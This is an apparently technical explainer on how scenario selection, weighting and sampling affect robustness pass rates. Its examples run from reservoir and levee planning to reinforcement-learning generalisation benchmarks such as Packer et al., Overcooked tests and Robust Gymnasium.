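If drought and flood severity each remain uniformly distributed, correlation between them changes the scores of the two reservoir policies but cannot put B ahead. A's score ranges from 70%, when one severity is high exactly when the other is low, to 80%, when the two are always equal. B's score ranges from 65% to 70%. For most pairs of policies, correlation could change which one scores higher, so the analyst has to decide which combinations of conditions are plausible.

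### Weights and units

Planners call an analysis "scenario-neutral" if it treats all sampled scenarios as equally likely at first and leaves their actual likelihoods for later. The results of uniform sampling, which seems the natural way to do this, depend on the units.

Suppose a second analyst measures drought severity as z = x² and draws z uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that x is at most c is then c², as with the density 2x. This analyst gets 57.6% for A and 63.2% for B and recommends B. The first analyst, who sampled the same range of droughts uniformly in x, recommends A.

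Real models have the same problem. In a well-known model of lake pollution, the natural removal rate of phosphorus might range from 0.1 to 0.45 per year. Its reciprocal, roughly the number of years the phosphorus would stay in the lake, then ranges from 2.2 to 10. Sampling the number of years uniformly puts half of the scenarios above 6.1 years, while sampling the rate uniformly puts only 18% there. The idea of neutrality gives no reason to prefer either method.

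Whateley, Steinschneider and Brown (2014), in *A climate change range‐based method for estimating robustness for water resources supply*, measure robustness by the range of climate changes over which a water system performs acceptably. They used it to compare current and optimised reservoir operations in the northeastern United States. They describe the measure as independent of assumptions about the future climate. It doesn't rely on any particular climate projection, but the size of the acceptable region on a chart of temperature against rainfall, for example, still depends on the scales and limits of the axes. They also offer a "climate-informed" version that uses climate projections. That version depends on how far the projections can be trusted, but readers can inspect that assumption.

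Doss-Gollin and Keller (2022), in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, go further and state subjective probabilities explicitly, using the example of a homeowner deciding how high to raise a house against coastal floods. People who disagree about the probabilities can challenge an explicit distribution more easily than one that comes from the choice of axes.

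### Ways of drawing scenarios

After settling the factors, ranges and weights, the analyst can still draw the scenarios in several ways. Independent random draws may put several scenarios in one part of a factor's range and none in another. Latin hypercube sampling covers each range more evenly. To draw ten scenarios, the analyst divides each factor's range into ten equally likely slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of the different factors at random.

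In the reservoir example, a Latin hypercube of ten scenarios always contains exactly two droughts above 0.8 and one flood above 0.9. Policy A therefore passes in eight scenarios if that flood coincides with one of the two droughts (a 20% chance) and in seven otherwise. It passes in 7.2 on average, which matches the true rate of 72%. The standard deviation of the estimated pass rate is 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for independent draws. The gain is this large because A's requirements each depend on a single factor and the limits fall exactly on the edges of slices. In a complicated model it could be much smaller. The earlier confidence intervals don't apply here, so the analyst has to estimate the error by generating several separate Latin hypercubes and comparing their results.

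Sobol sequences, another common choice, follow a fixed rule that spreads points evenly across all factors at once. A regular grid is simpler but can mislead when a limit falls on a grid point. If the analyst divides the square into 100 equal cells and tests the centre of each, A correctly scores 72%, but B scores 70% instead of 66.5%, because the highest drought value tested is 0.95, exactly B's limit. Grids also grow quickly with the number of factors. Ten values for each of ten factors would require ten billion runs.

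Many planners take their scenarios from existing climate-model runs instead of sampling their own. Modelling centres choose which emissions scenarios to run and how often, so the number of runs of each kind reflects their budgets and interests as well as what is plausible. A planner who counts every run equally therefore gives more weight to the emissions scenarios that the centres ran more often.

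The Bureau of Reclamation took its 400 Colorado River traces from five such collections.

| Collection | Basis | Traces available | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | Flows recorded from 1988 to 2023 | 36 | 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate-model projections | 64 | 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Past flows with a drying trend and larger swings | 100 | 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | A 16th-century drought reconstructed from natural records | 100 | 50 |
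| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Older climate projections with ancient sequences of wet and dry years | 5,600 | 150 |

A policy that passed in every Stress Test trace and failed in all the others would score 9%, or 20% if each collection had the same total weight.

To choose the last 200 traces, Reclamation used the Kennard–Stone algorithm, which repeatedly adds the trace that differs most from those already in the set. Reclamation compared traces on 13 statistics, such as the driest single year and the wettest 20-year average. The algorithm fills gaps well, but it favors unusual traces. A pattern that appeared in thousands of the 5,600 traces might appear in only a few of the 150.

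It would also tend to select implausible extremes. Reclamation therefore first removed 996 very wet traces from the last collection, so that doubtful high flows wouldn't make the final set wetter. It did not filter the CMIP5-LOCA traces this way, and they account for most of the wettest single years in the final set. Removing wet traces probably lowers the share of scenarios in which the lakes stay above a minimum level and raises the share in which the spillway isn't used.

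About half of the 400 traces have a lower average flow than the river had from 1988 to 2024, and over a quarter are drier than the drought years from 2000 to 2024. Planners who think the recent drought is temporary would presumably want fewer dry traces, and those who expect continued drying might want more.

Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check whether a smaller set of scenarios adequately represents a large collection. They select subsets of the collection, rank the policies on each subset, and compare the results with a baseline ranking. They then predict how accurate a subset's ranking will be from measures of how well the subset fills the space of scenarios. The method does not test whether the collection itself represents the future.

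### Reweighting stored runs

An analyst who has already simulated every policy doesn't have to start again when someone proposes a different distribution. The weight of each stored run is the density ratio introduced earlier, with f for the new distribution and h for the one used to draw the scenarios:

w(s) = f(s) / h(s)

and the new estimate is the total weight of the passing runs divided by the number of runs. If the weights don't add up to the number of runs, the analyst can divide by their total instead.

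In the reservoir example h is 1 everywhere, so changing the density of droughts to 2x gives each run the weight 2x. Applied to the ten draws from the earlier example, this gives:

| Scenario | Drought x | Weight | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 | fails | passes |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.74 | passes | fails |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.28 | passes | passes |
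| 5 | 0.97 | 1.94 | fails | fails |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | fails | fails |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.42 | passes | passes |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | passes | fails |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.98 | passes | passes |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.16 | passes | passes |

The weights add up to 10.12. A's passing runs have a total weight of 5.92 and B's have 6.84, so the estimates are 58.5% for A and 67.6% for B, compared with true values of 57.6% and 63.2%. The ten old runs reproduce the change in ranking here, but a sample this small could also have ranked A above B.

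Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues brought this method into Robust Decision Making in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (2022). They credit it to Beckman and McKay (1987) and note that importance sampling uses the same formula. In importance sampling, the analyst knows the distribution that matters and deliberately draws from another one to get more runs in important regions. Ciullo and colleagues instead start with runs from a uniform distribution and estimate what the results would have been under many others. Other researchers had repeated the entire analysis for each distribution, which takes far more computing time.

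In a study of flood protection along the lower Po in northern Italy, the main uncertainty was the water level at which each of 52 stretches of levee would breach. In 4,500 runs, the researchers drew these levels uniformly between the top of the levee and two metres below it. They then reweighted the runs to match 15 bell-shaped distributions, with centres between 0.6 and 1.3 metres below the top.

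Ciullo and colleagues considered leaving the levees alone, raising some of them or strengthening them. An option passed in a given area if the damage from a flood with a 0.2% chance of occurring each year stayed below a threshold. They chose a threshold that damage exceeded in about a quarter of runs with the existing levees, so doing nothing passes about 75% of the time by design.

| Area | No change | Raise | Strengthen | Best under the 15 other distributions |
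|---|---|---|---|---|
| cros_seccB | 74% | 80% | 100% | Strengthen in all |
| ogli_mincB | 75% | 75% | 81% | Raise in all |
| cros_seccC | 74% | 79% | 69% | Raise in all |
| ogli_mincC | 74% | 76% | 62% | Raise if levees are weak, no change if strong |
| secc_panaA | 74% | 72% | 66% | Raise if levees are weak, no change if strong |

In ogli_mincB, strengthening ranks first under the uniform distribution and under none of the others. The uniform distribution gives much more weight to levees that breach at the top or two metres below it, and to very weak stretches next to very strong ones. If engineers think such cases are rare, the uniform ranking is a poor guide for that area. In the last two areas, the decision depends on how strong the levees are, which engineers can investigate.

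Reweighting can't show how a policy performs in conditions that nobody simulated, such as a drought of 1.3 when the runs only include droughts up to 1. The reweighted score is also unreliable when a few runs have most of the weight. Suppose an expert expects only droughts between 0.9 and 1. Among the ten draws, only scenario 5 is in that range, and both policies fail in it. Both therefore get a reweighted score of zero, even though B's true pass rate under the expert's distribution is 35%.

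A common warning sign is a low effective number of runs,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals the actual number when all the weights are equal. In the table of ten draws it is about 7.5, and for the expert's distribution it is 1.

The effective number of runs falls quickly when the analyst changes the distributions of several factors at once, because the weights multiply. With the distributions in the Po study, reweighting one stretch of levee reduces the effective number from 4,500 to about 2,400. Reweighting five independent stretches reduces it to about 190, and reweighting ten reduces it to about eight. The rankings under the 15 distributions are therefore trustworthy only if breaches in a few stretches determine the damage in each area and the weights cover just those stretches. For larger changes, the analyst needs new runs.

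### Changing the scenarios while keeping the policies

McPhail and colleagues tested the effect of scenario selection on a much larger scale, using the lake-pollution model. In the model, a town releases phosphorus into a lake for 100 years, and a policy sets how much it may release each year. Releasing more helps the economy, but beyond a threshold the lake deteriorates sharply. Five quantities were uncertain, including the natural inflow of pollution and the rate at which the lake removes it.

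McPhail and colleagues simulated 4,611 policies in 18,000 scenarios, grouped the scenarios into 300 sets of 20 to 100, and calculated 11 robustness measures, including the pass rate, for each set. Some sets covered the whole space uniformly. Others clustered around four very different futures, as happens when planners use many climate models but only a few emissions scenarios. The rest followed a line from the best conditions to the worst, so the bad values of every factor occurred together.

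Changing the type of scenario set usually changed the robustness values by more than 10%. The clustered sets differed most from the others because they missed some levels of performance. The effect was smaller for the town's economic results, which changed gradually across the space of scenarios, than for pollution, which could jump when the lake crossed its threshold.

Some of these differences must be due to chance. With 20 independent draws per set, two estimates of a true pass rate of 70% would differ by about 12 percentage points on average, and with 100 draws by about 5. But McPhail and colleagues found that the number of scenarios usually made little difference when they compared different types of set, which suggests that coverage was the main cause of the differences.

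The rankings changed much less. McPhail and colleagues compared them with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. Agreement was high for most measures. The main exceptions were the three measures of the spread or shape of the results, and the best-case measure, under which most policies tied at 100% reliability. They did not name the pass rate as an exception.

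This stability helps planners who only need a ranking, but there are reasons to expect less of it elsewhere. McPhail and colleagues scored pollution and economic results separately. In every scenario, a policy that releases less phosphorus every year does at least as well on pollution as a laxer one, so the choice of scenarios cannot reverse their order on that measure. The ranking of the reservoir policies reverses only because the analyst also requires flood protection, where policy A is better. Scoring the lake policies by the share of scenarios in which they meet both pollution and economic requirements might have produced more reversals.

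High overall agreement can also hide changes near the top of the ranking. The 4,611 policies form about 10.6 million pairs, and without ties a tau of 0.9 would still leave about 530,000 pairs in opposite orders. The town will choose from the best few policies, whose scores may be very close. McPhail and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with fewer policies, and they expect their specific results to apply only to this case.

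A study of a real river found larger changes. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, modelled hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado basin. Under the law there, those with older rights receive water first. Quinn and colleagues used four sets of scenarios:

- uniform samples centred on recent historical conditions
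- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the distant past
- uniform samples wide enough to cover all of the above

One study compared water users, not policies. For each user, it calculated robustness and how much each feature of the river's flow contributed to the variation in shortages. Both the ranking of users and the most important features changed with the set of scenarios. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages among users could differ starkly.

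Although the study did not rank policies, these changes matter in practice because planners use this type of analysis to decide which conditions to monitor and whom to protect. The wrong set of scenarios could lead them to watch the wrong warning sign. Two of the four sets were uniform samples that differed only in centre and width, yet planners would call both neutral. Reed, who worked on the study, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and recommends varying the design of the scenarios as well as the scenarios themselves.

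The two studies are compatible, because rankings are most likely to change when the policies or users being ranked fail for different reasons. McPhail and colleagues compared thousands of policies for one lake, many of which probably had a natural order. Quinn and colleagues compared users with different locations, needs and legal rights, who could be vulnerable to different kinds of drought.

### Scenarios that no policy can pass

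Some scenarios are so severe that every policy fails. If they make up a share u of the sample, no policy's pass rate can exceed 1 − u. A regulator who demands a 95% pass rate would reject every policy whenever u is above 5%.

Adding impossible scenarios doesn't change how policies rank by pass rate, but it makes the ranking harder to establish. Extending the droughts to 1.6 reduces A's lead over B from 5.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Detecting the smaller lead would take about 1,100 shared scenarios instead of 680, because both policies are certain to fail in more of the runs.

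Whether to remove scenarios that none of the tested policies can pass depends on the purpose. They waste computing time if the analyst only wants to choose between operating rules, because every rule fails them. They have to stay in an estimate of how likely a city is to run out of water, because that estimate must include unavoidable shortages. Removing them could also hide the case for a second reservoir, which can make some of them manageable. An analyst can report both the pass rate p over all scenarios and the pass rate p/(1 − u) over those that at least one tested policy can pass, where u is the share that none can pass.

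It is hard to tell which scenarios are impossible to pass. The method in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) keeps a test case only if at least one policy in a group passes it, and prefers cases that many of the others fail. To avoid collecting near-copies of one difficult situation, it also sorts the cases by how the policies behave in them and keeps the hardest of each type.

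Betten and colleagues tested policies on simplified versions of four Atari games. Each test case was a situation in the middle of a game, with all later random events fixed in advance, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. Two search methods generated difficult situations. The share of these that at least one policy could pass ranged from about 40% to 90%, depending on the game and the search method. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were impossible to pass.

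A scenario is solvable if any policy passes it, but it may still be solvable when every tested policy fails. If the tested policies share a weakness, filtering out the scenarios they all fail removes the ones that would expose it. Suppose a new reservoir policy, C, passes if x ≤ 0.88 and y ≤ 0.82. Over the whole square it scores 72.2%, slightly more than A. If the analyst keeps only the scenarios that A or B can pass, which cover 82.5% of the square, A scores 87.3% and C only 86.3%, because some of the discarded scenarios were ones that C alone could pass. The policies used for filtering therefore need to be as varied as those the test will later compare.

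### Small and difficult test sets

The test cases that Betten and colleagues selected were hard even for good policies. In the submarine game Seaquest, 20 strong policies that were not used to select the cases failed an average of 92% of the cases in one set. They would not necessarily fail 92% of ordinary games, because the researchers searched for difficult situations, and the failure rate depends on how thoroughly they searched.

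To estimate a pass rate for ordinary use, an analyst needs to know how often each kind of scenario occurs there. Suppose a reservoir test uses only droughts above 0.8. A scores 0% and B scores 52.5%. If such droughts make up 20% of ordinary conditions, and separate tests on milder droughts give A 90% and B 70%, the overall pass rates are

A: 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 90% = 72%

B: 0.2 × 52.5% + 0.8 × 70% = 66.5%

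The difficult test alone would have favored B. This correction works because the analyst knows how common severe droughts are and also tested mild ones. When a search algorithm repeatedly alters scenarios until policies fail, the resulting scenarios have no known sampling density h, so the analyst can't calculate the weights f/h. These scenarios are still useful for finding faults and checking whether a new version has fixed them.

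A small test can also be designed to predict the result of a larger one. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh et al., 2023) introduced a method for this called RPOSST. The developer first runs a few policies on every test case in a large pool. The algorithm then looks for a small number of cases, and weights for them, so that the weighted average comes close to each policy's score on the full pool. Since the developer may not know how important each case will be later, the algorithm considers several possible weightings of the pool.

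The algorithm treats the problem as a game against an opponent. In each round, it proposes weights for each possible small test, the opponent picks the policies and pool weightings for which that test is least accurate, and the algorithm adjusts its weights. Morrill and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the error in these unfavorable cases comes close to the smallest that any test of the same size could achieve. The proof covers new policies only if their results are mixtures of the original policies' results.

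In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, RPOSST reduced a pool of races against 46 opponents to races against two, and selected the same two in 90 of 100 repetitions with different policies held back. One was a weak opponent that separated the worst policies from the rest, and the other won about half of its races. Races against these two gave the same top three policies as the full pool. When Morrill and colleagues also penalised collisions, the errors were larger, and RPOSST did no better than simpler methods.

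Policy C shows why the new policies have to resemble the old ones. Three scenarios are enough to reproduce the scores of A and B exactly:

| Drought x | Flood y | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.385 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.335 | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.280 | fails | passes | passes |
| | | **Weighted score** | **72%** | **66.5%** | **100%** |

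C passes all three, although its true pass rate is 72.2%. A developer who narrows down the candidates with a small test can avoid this mistake by running the remaining ones on the full pool.

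## What reinforcement-learning experiments show under changed conditions

In reinforcement learning, a developer chooses scenarios for training a policy and for testing it. A policy usually does best in conditions like those it trained in, so its pass rate depends on how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Researchers measure this effect by changing the simulator after training, or by starting a policy in situations it would not reach by itself.

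### How the measure carries over

Each test episode again counts as one scenario, but a scenario now includes the simulator's parameters, such as a robot's weight and the friction of the floor, along with the starting state and any random noise. A requirement can be a task goal, a minimum return or a safety limit, and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. The task goal is for a robot arm to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. The minimum return is 900 points, at which a simulated racing car counts as having solved its track. The safety limit requires the arm to stay below 20 penalty points per episode for pushing its joints to their limits.

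A minimum return can be a misleading criterion for success when conditions change, because the reward often depends on the conditions. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) points out that a slightly heavier body changes the energy a robot uses, and so its return, even if the robot walks just as far. Packer, Gao and colleagues therefore counted the episodes in which the robot covered a set distance.

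### What an average return can hide

Reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally reported the average return. Suppose two policies play a cooking game that awards 20 points for each soup. The first policy serves ten soups in 95% of games, but in the other 5% its partner blocks its way and it serves none. The second serves nine soups in every game. The first has the higher average, 190 points against 180. But if the requirement is at least five soups, the first passes in 95% of games and the second in all of them.

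Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one test, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, and the policy has to move out of the way. In another, the partner has stopped playing, and the policy has to take over its work. Other tests start with clutter on the counters or with the wrong object in the policy's hands. A policy passes if it does the obviously sensible thing within a time limit. Knott and colleagues ran each kind of test from several slightly different positions, because a learned policy can react to details that shouldn't matter.

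No policy trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A program that plans its moves scored 86% on the tests with unusual situations and 95% on those with unusual partners.

Knott and colleagues found that test scores and average rewards often did not change together. Starting the training games from more varied situations raised the test scores but lowered the average reward. Training with a mixture of two types of simulated partner raised the average reward but left the test scores about the same.

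Unlike the usual evaluation, which averages rewards over ordinary games, the tests count passes and deliberately create rare situations. Creating rare situations probably matters more. If a partner stops playing in one game out of 1,000, a policy that always fails when this happens loses only about 0.1 percentage points of its pass rate over ordinary games, which is as easy to overlook as a small drop in average reward.

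As with other deliberately chosen test sets, a score of 65% is not the probability that a policy will work well in ordinary use. Knott and colleagues note that people change their behaviour once they start playing with a policy, so even a trial with human players may not represent later use. They decided against searching for the worst possible partner because it could stand at the delivery counter and make the scenario impossible for any policy.

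### Inside and outside the training range

Packer and colleagues were among the first to systematically compare how policies perform inside and outside their training conditions. They used six standard simulated tasks, each with a clear criterion of success.

| Task | Conditions varied | An episode succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force, pole length, pole mass | a pole on a cart stays up for at least 195 of 200 steps |
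| MountainCar | Push force, car mass | the car reaches the hilltop within 110 steps |
| Acrobot | Length, mass and moment of inertia of the links | the end of a two-link pendulum reaches a set height within 80 steps |
| Pendulum | Length, mass | the pendulum stays within 60° of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps |
| HalfCheetah | Motor power, body density, joint friction | a two-legged robot walks 20 metres |
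| Hopper | Motor power, body density, joint friction | a one-legged robot travels 20 metres |

Each task had three versions. In the fixed version, every parameter kept its default value. In the random version, the simulator drew each parameter uniformly from a range around the default at the start of every episode. In the extreme version, it drew each parameter from two ranges just outside that one. For Pendulum, length and mass both default to 1. They fall between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme version.

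The extreme scenarios for Pendulum lie in the four corners of a square from 0.5 to 1.5, because both parameters are extreme at the same time. These corners cover 25% of the square and the random version covers another 25%, so neither version includes the remaining half, where one parameter is extreme and the other is ordinary. For HalfCheetah, which has three parameters, both versions miss 75% of the wider range. The success rate in the extreme version therefore doesn't measure success over the whole wider range.

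Packer and colleagues tested two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy to raise its average return. They also tested two additions meant to help policies cope with new conditions. EPOpt trains mainly on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. RL² gives the policy a memory of its recent actions and rewards so it can adapt to its current environment. They trained each policy for 15,000 episodes, then tested it on 1,000.

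The table shows average success rates over the six tasks. "Fixed" and "random" mean training and testing in the same version. The last column combines three tests outside the training conditions: from fixed to random, from fixed to extreme and from random to extreme. The first four rows are for networks without memory.

| Algorithm | Fixed | Random | Outside training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
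| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. Training in varied conditions was enough for fairly good results in similar conditions. The simulated cheetah also learned to lean forward and take shorter, stiffer steps, which made it slower but helped it recover from falls.

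EPOpt with PPO is an important exception to the conclusion, with the highest scores in the first two columns. The Pendulum and Hopper tasks account for almost all of its 15-point lead over plain PPO in the random version. Outside the training conditions it leads by 11 points, nine of which come from Pendulum, where plain PPO failed to learn even the fixed version. These averages therefore reflect both whether training worked and how robust the resulting policies were.

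The way the last column combines its three tests adds to this effect. Packer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the three success rates (the cube root of their product), so a policy that fails completely in one test scores zero however well it does in the other two.

On HalfCheetah, PPO succeeded in 97% of episodes in the fixed version and 95% in the random version, but its combined score outside the training conditions was 39%. Scenarios further from the training conditions aren't always harder, though. On MountainCar, several algorithms did better outside their training conditions than inside. Packer and colleagues traced this to the extreme version, where many cars had a strong push and could climb the hill easily.

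Results also varied between training runs. For Hopper in the fixed version, EPOpt with PPO had an average success rate of 59% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. Some runs must have produced good policies and others nearly useless ones. Each policy was tested on 1,000 episodes, so sampling error is far too small to explain this, and most of the variation came from training. Estimating the success rate of a training method, rather than of one finished policy, therefore requires several training runs.

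### States a policy never visits

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the state of a game instead of its physics. They divide the valid states into three groups:

- on-policy states, which the trained policy visits when it plays from the normal start
- off-policy states, which the trained policy doesn't visit but another policy could reach
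- unreachable states, which are valid but which no policy can reach from the normal start

A tester can produce off-policy states by making the policy take a few random actions, or by letting a person or another policy play the start of the game. Producing unreachable states requires changing the game. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and avoids five enemies. The player earns points the first time it covers each line segment.

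In the leading example, the researchers filled in a single segment before the game began and changed nothing else. This put the trained policy slightly closer to completing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The policy had never seen this state in training. The researchers had not searched for the most damaging change, as an adversarial attack would.

The example compares two returns and does not report a pass rate, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. It also exposes a weakness in some pass rates. If the game and the policy are both deterministic and every episode begins in the same state, 1,000 test episodes are one scenario run 1,000 times, and a policy could pass all of them by repeating one memorised sequence of actions.

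Starting from off-policy states makes memorising harder, but Witty and colleagues argue that this doesn't always prevent it. In a small grid world, a policy could visit every reachable state during training and store the best action for each in a table. It would then pass a test started from any of those states without having learned anything that applies to a new one, and only a test in unreachable states could reveal this.

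Some unreachable states will never occur in use either, so failing in them does no harm. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing changes that reflect the variation expected in deployment. This requires the same judgement as choosing scenarios for a reservoir.

### Five sources of change

Packer and colleagues changed the physics of a task, and Witty and colleagues changed its state. A policy can also receive worse observations or run on different hardware. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, organise these possibilities by writing the probability of one step of interaction as a product:

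p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor corresponds to one source of change:

- **Starting state, p(s) at the start of an episode:** a robot begins in a different part of a room.
- **Observation, p(o | s):** a camera moves or a sensor becomes noisy.
- **Policy implementation, p(a | s, o):** the same policy runs at lower numerical precision and sometimes selects a different action.
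- **Dynamics, p(s′ | s, a):** the floor becomes slippery, so the same action has a different effect.
- **Reward, p(r | s, a, s′):** the same result earns a different number of points.

Changing the reward after training cannot affect a policy's behaviour unless the policy receives the reward as an input, as RL² policies do. For most trained policies, the pass rate therefore stays the same if the requirement is a task goal, but it can change if the requirement is a minimum return.

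Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose a robot starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but a new camera mirrors the image, so the robot still appears to start on the left 70% of the time. A developer who checks only the first image of each episode would not notice either change, although two of the five factors are now different.

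Wibowo and colleagues argue that good results under one source of change do not show that a policy is robust to another. Some of their evidence comes from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues for policies that use camera images. The table gives success rates for a simulated robot hand under the harder of two levels of change. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the rates for the original scene from published training curves.

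| Method | Original scene | Changed colours | Changed camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 22% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| CURL | 86% | 1% | 23% |
| SRM | 67% | 37% | 13% |
| SVEA | 51% | 23% | 10% |

Of the methods compared, VRL3 has the highest success rate in the original scene and the lowest when the colours change. PIE-G does best with new colours, and SGQN with a new camera view. A developer who tested only one kind of change could easily choose the wrong method for the other kind.

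In the taxonomy, new colours count as a change in the starting state because the simulator sets them at the beginning. So do new weather and new road layouts in a driving simulator. SVEA's average return was about 90 in its original driving conditions and 98 in mildly different weather, but only 3 on new road layouts. Robustness to one change therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes from the same source, so testing each of the five sources once would still leave large gaps.

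Wibowo and colleagues mostly compare methods by the percentage of original performance lost. This can favor a method that was worse to begin with. When the camera view changed only slightly, SRM lost 9% of its original success rate and SGQN lost 18%. But SGQN still succeeded in 73% of episodes, compared with 61% for SRM, and a user would normally prefer the higher success rate.

They also ran their own experiment in a grid world, where three algorithms had to steer around ten obstacles to reach a target. After 250 training episodes, they changed one source and let the algorithms learn for another 150. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

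| Source | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortly before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Starting state | Start on the right side, not the bottom | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Observation | View shifted by one cell in both directions | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Policy implementation | Rounded values when selecting an action | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Dynamics | Moving obstacles | 80% | 59% | 46% |
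| Reward | Smaller reward for the target, higher cost of moving | 75% | 63% | 68% |

PPO had the lowest success rate before the change. It ranked first after the change in observations and last after the change in dynamics. These figures reflect both robustness and the ability to relearn, so they are not pass rates of finished policies. Each figure is also an average of the success rate over the preceding 50 episodes, so it lags behind changes in performance, and about a sixth of its weight comes from episodes before the change.

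The table can show that the best algorithm depends on the change, but not which source of change is generally the most dangerous. The five changes also differ in severity, and nobody can say whether shifting the view by one cell is a larger change than making the obstacles move.

### Disturbances and average returns in Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is shared software that makes it easier to test many sources of change. It offers more than 60 simulated tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a lasting change to the robot's body, or a change in its surroundings, such as wind. It can also come from an adversary that tries to make the policy fail. One available adversary is a large language model that receives a task description and the current state and reward, then returns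 a false state for the policy to act on.

Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often fell short on difficult tasks even when only one stage of the interaction was disturbed. Their framework defines the aim as a high expected return. Wibowo and colleagues summarise some scores for PPO on HalfCheetah, all of them average returns.

| Disturbance | Noise level 0.10 | Noise level 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
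| Noisy observations during testing | 901 | 616 |
| Noisy actions during testing | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Noisy rewards during training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Without noise, the average return was 5,751. Noisy observations lowered the return far more than noisy actions did, although equal noise levels don't necessarily mean equally serious disturbances. The policies trained with noisy rewards scored higher than the original one, but they were different policies tested without noise, so their scores don't measure how a finished policy responds to a disturbance.

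These averages are not enough to calculate pass rates. Suppose an episode passes if it earns at least half the normal return, or about 2,876 points. With noisy actions at the lower level, the robot might earn 3,790 in every episode and pass 100% of them. It might instead earn the normal 5,751 in 66% of episodes and nothing in the rest, and so pass only 66%. The average return is about the same in both cases, but if every episode had to pass, the robot would be acceptable only in the first.

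### The 2026 comparison of robust methods

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Their library contains 23 algorithms, 17 of them designed for robustness and some of those also for safety, and they tested policies under 273 disturbances. The main experiment covered 20 algorithms and 220 disturbances in walking, object handling, navigation and vehicle control. For the walking robots, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% to 40%, one factor at a time.

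The main results are average returns on a common scale:

S = 100 (R̄ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R̄ is a policy's average return and R_min and R_max are fixed reference values for the task. A score of 50 means that the average return is halfway between the references, not that half of the episodes succeeded. Chen and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each condition and training run. By setting a threshold for each task, they could have calculated pass rates from the same episodes.

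At the mildest level of disturbance, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones on average. At the most severe level, their lead fell to 5.1 points, and both groups scored much lower. This differs from Packer and colleagues' earlier finding that plain algorithms usually did better, but the two studies used different algorithms, tasks and measures.

Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on, so Chen and colleagues also compared each method with its own base algorithm where a matching one was available. Online methods learn by interacting with a simulator, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

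| Type of robust method | Lead over all standard methods | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes how the policy learns | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, varies the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes how the policy learns | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures with a model | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The methods that generate possible futures have the largest lead over standard methods, but most of that lead disappears when they are compared with their own base algorithm. The remaining lead is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9, so it may be zero.

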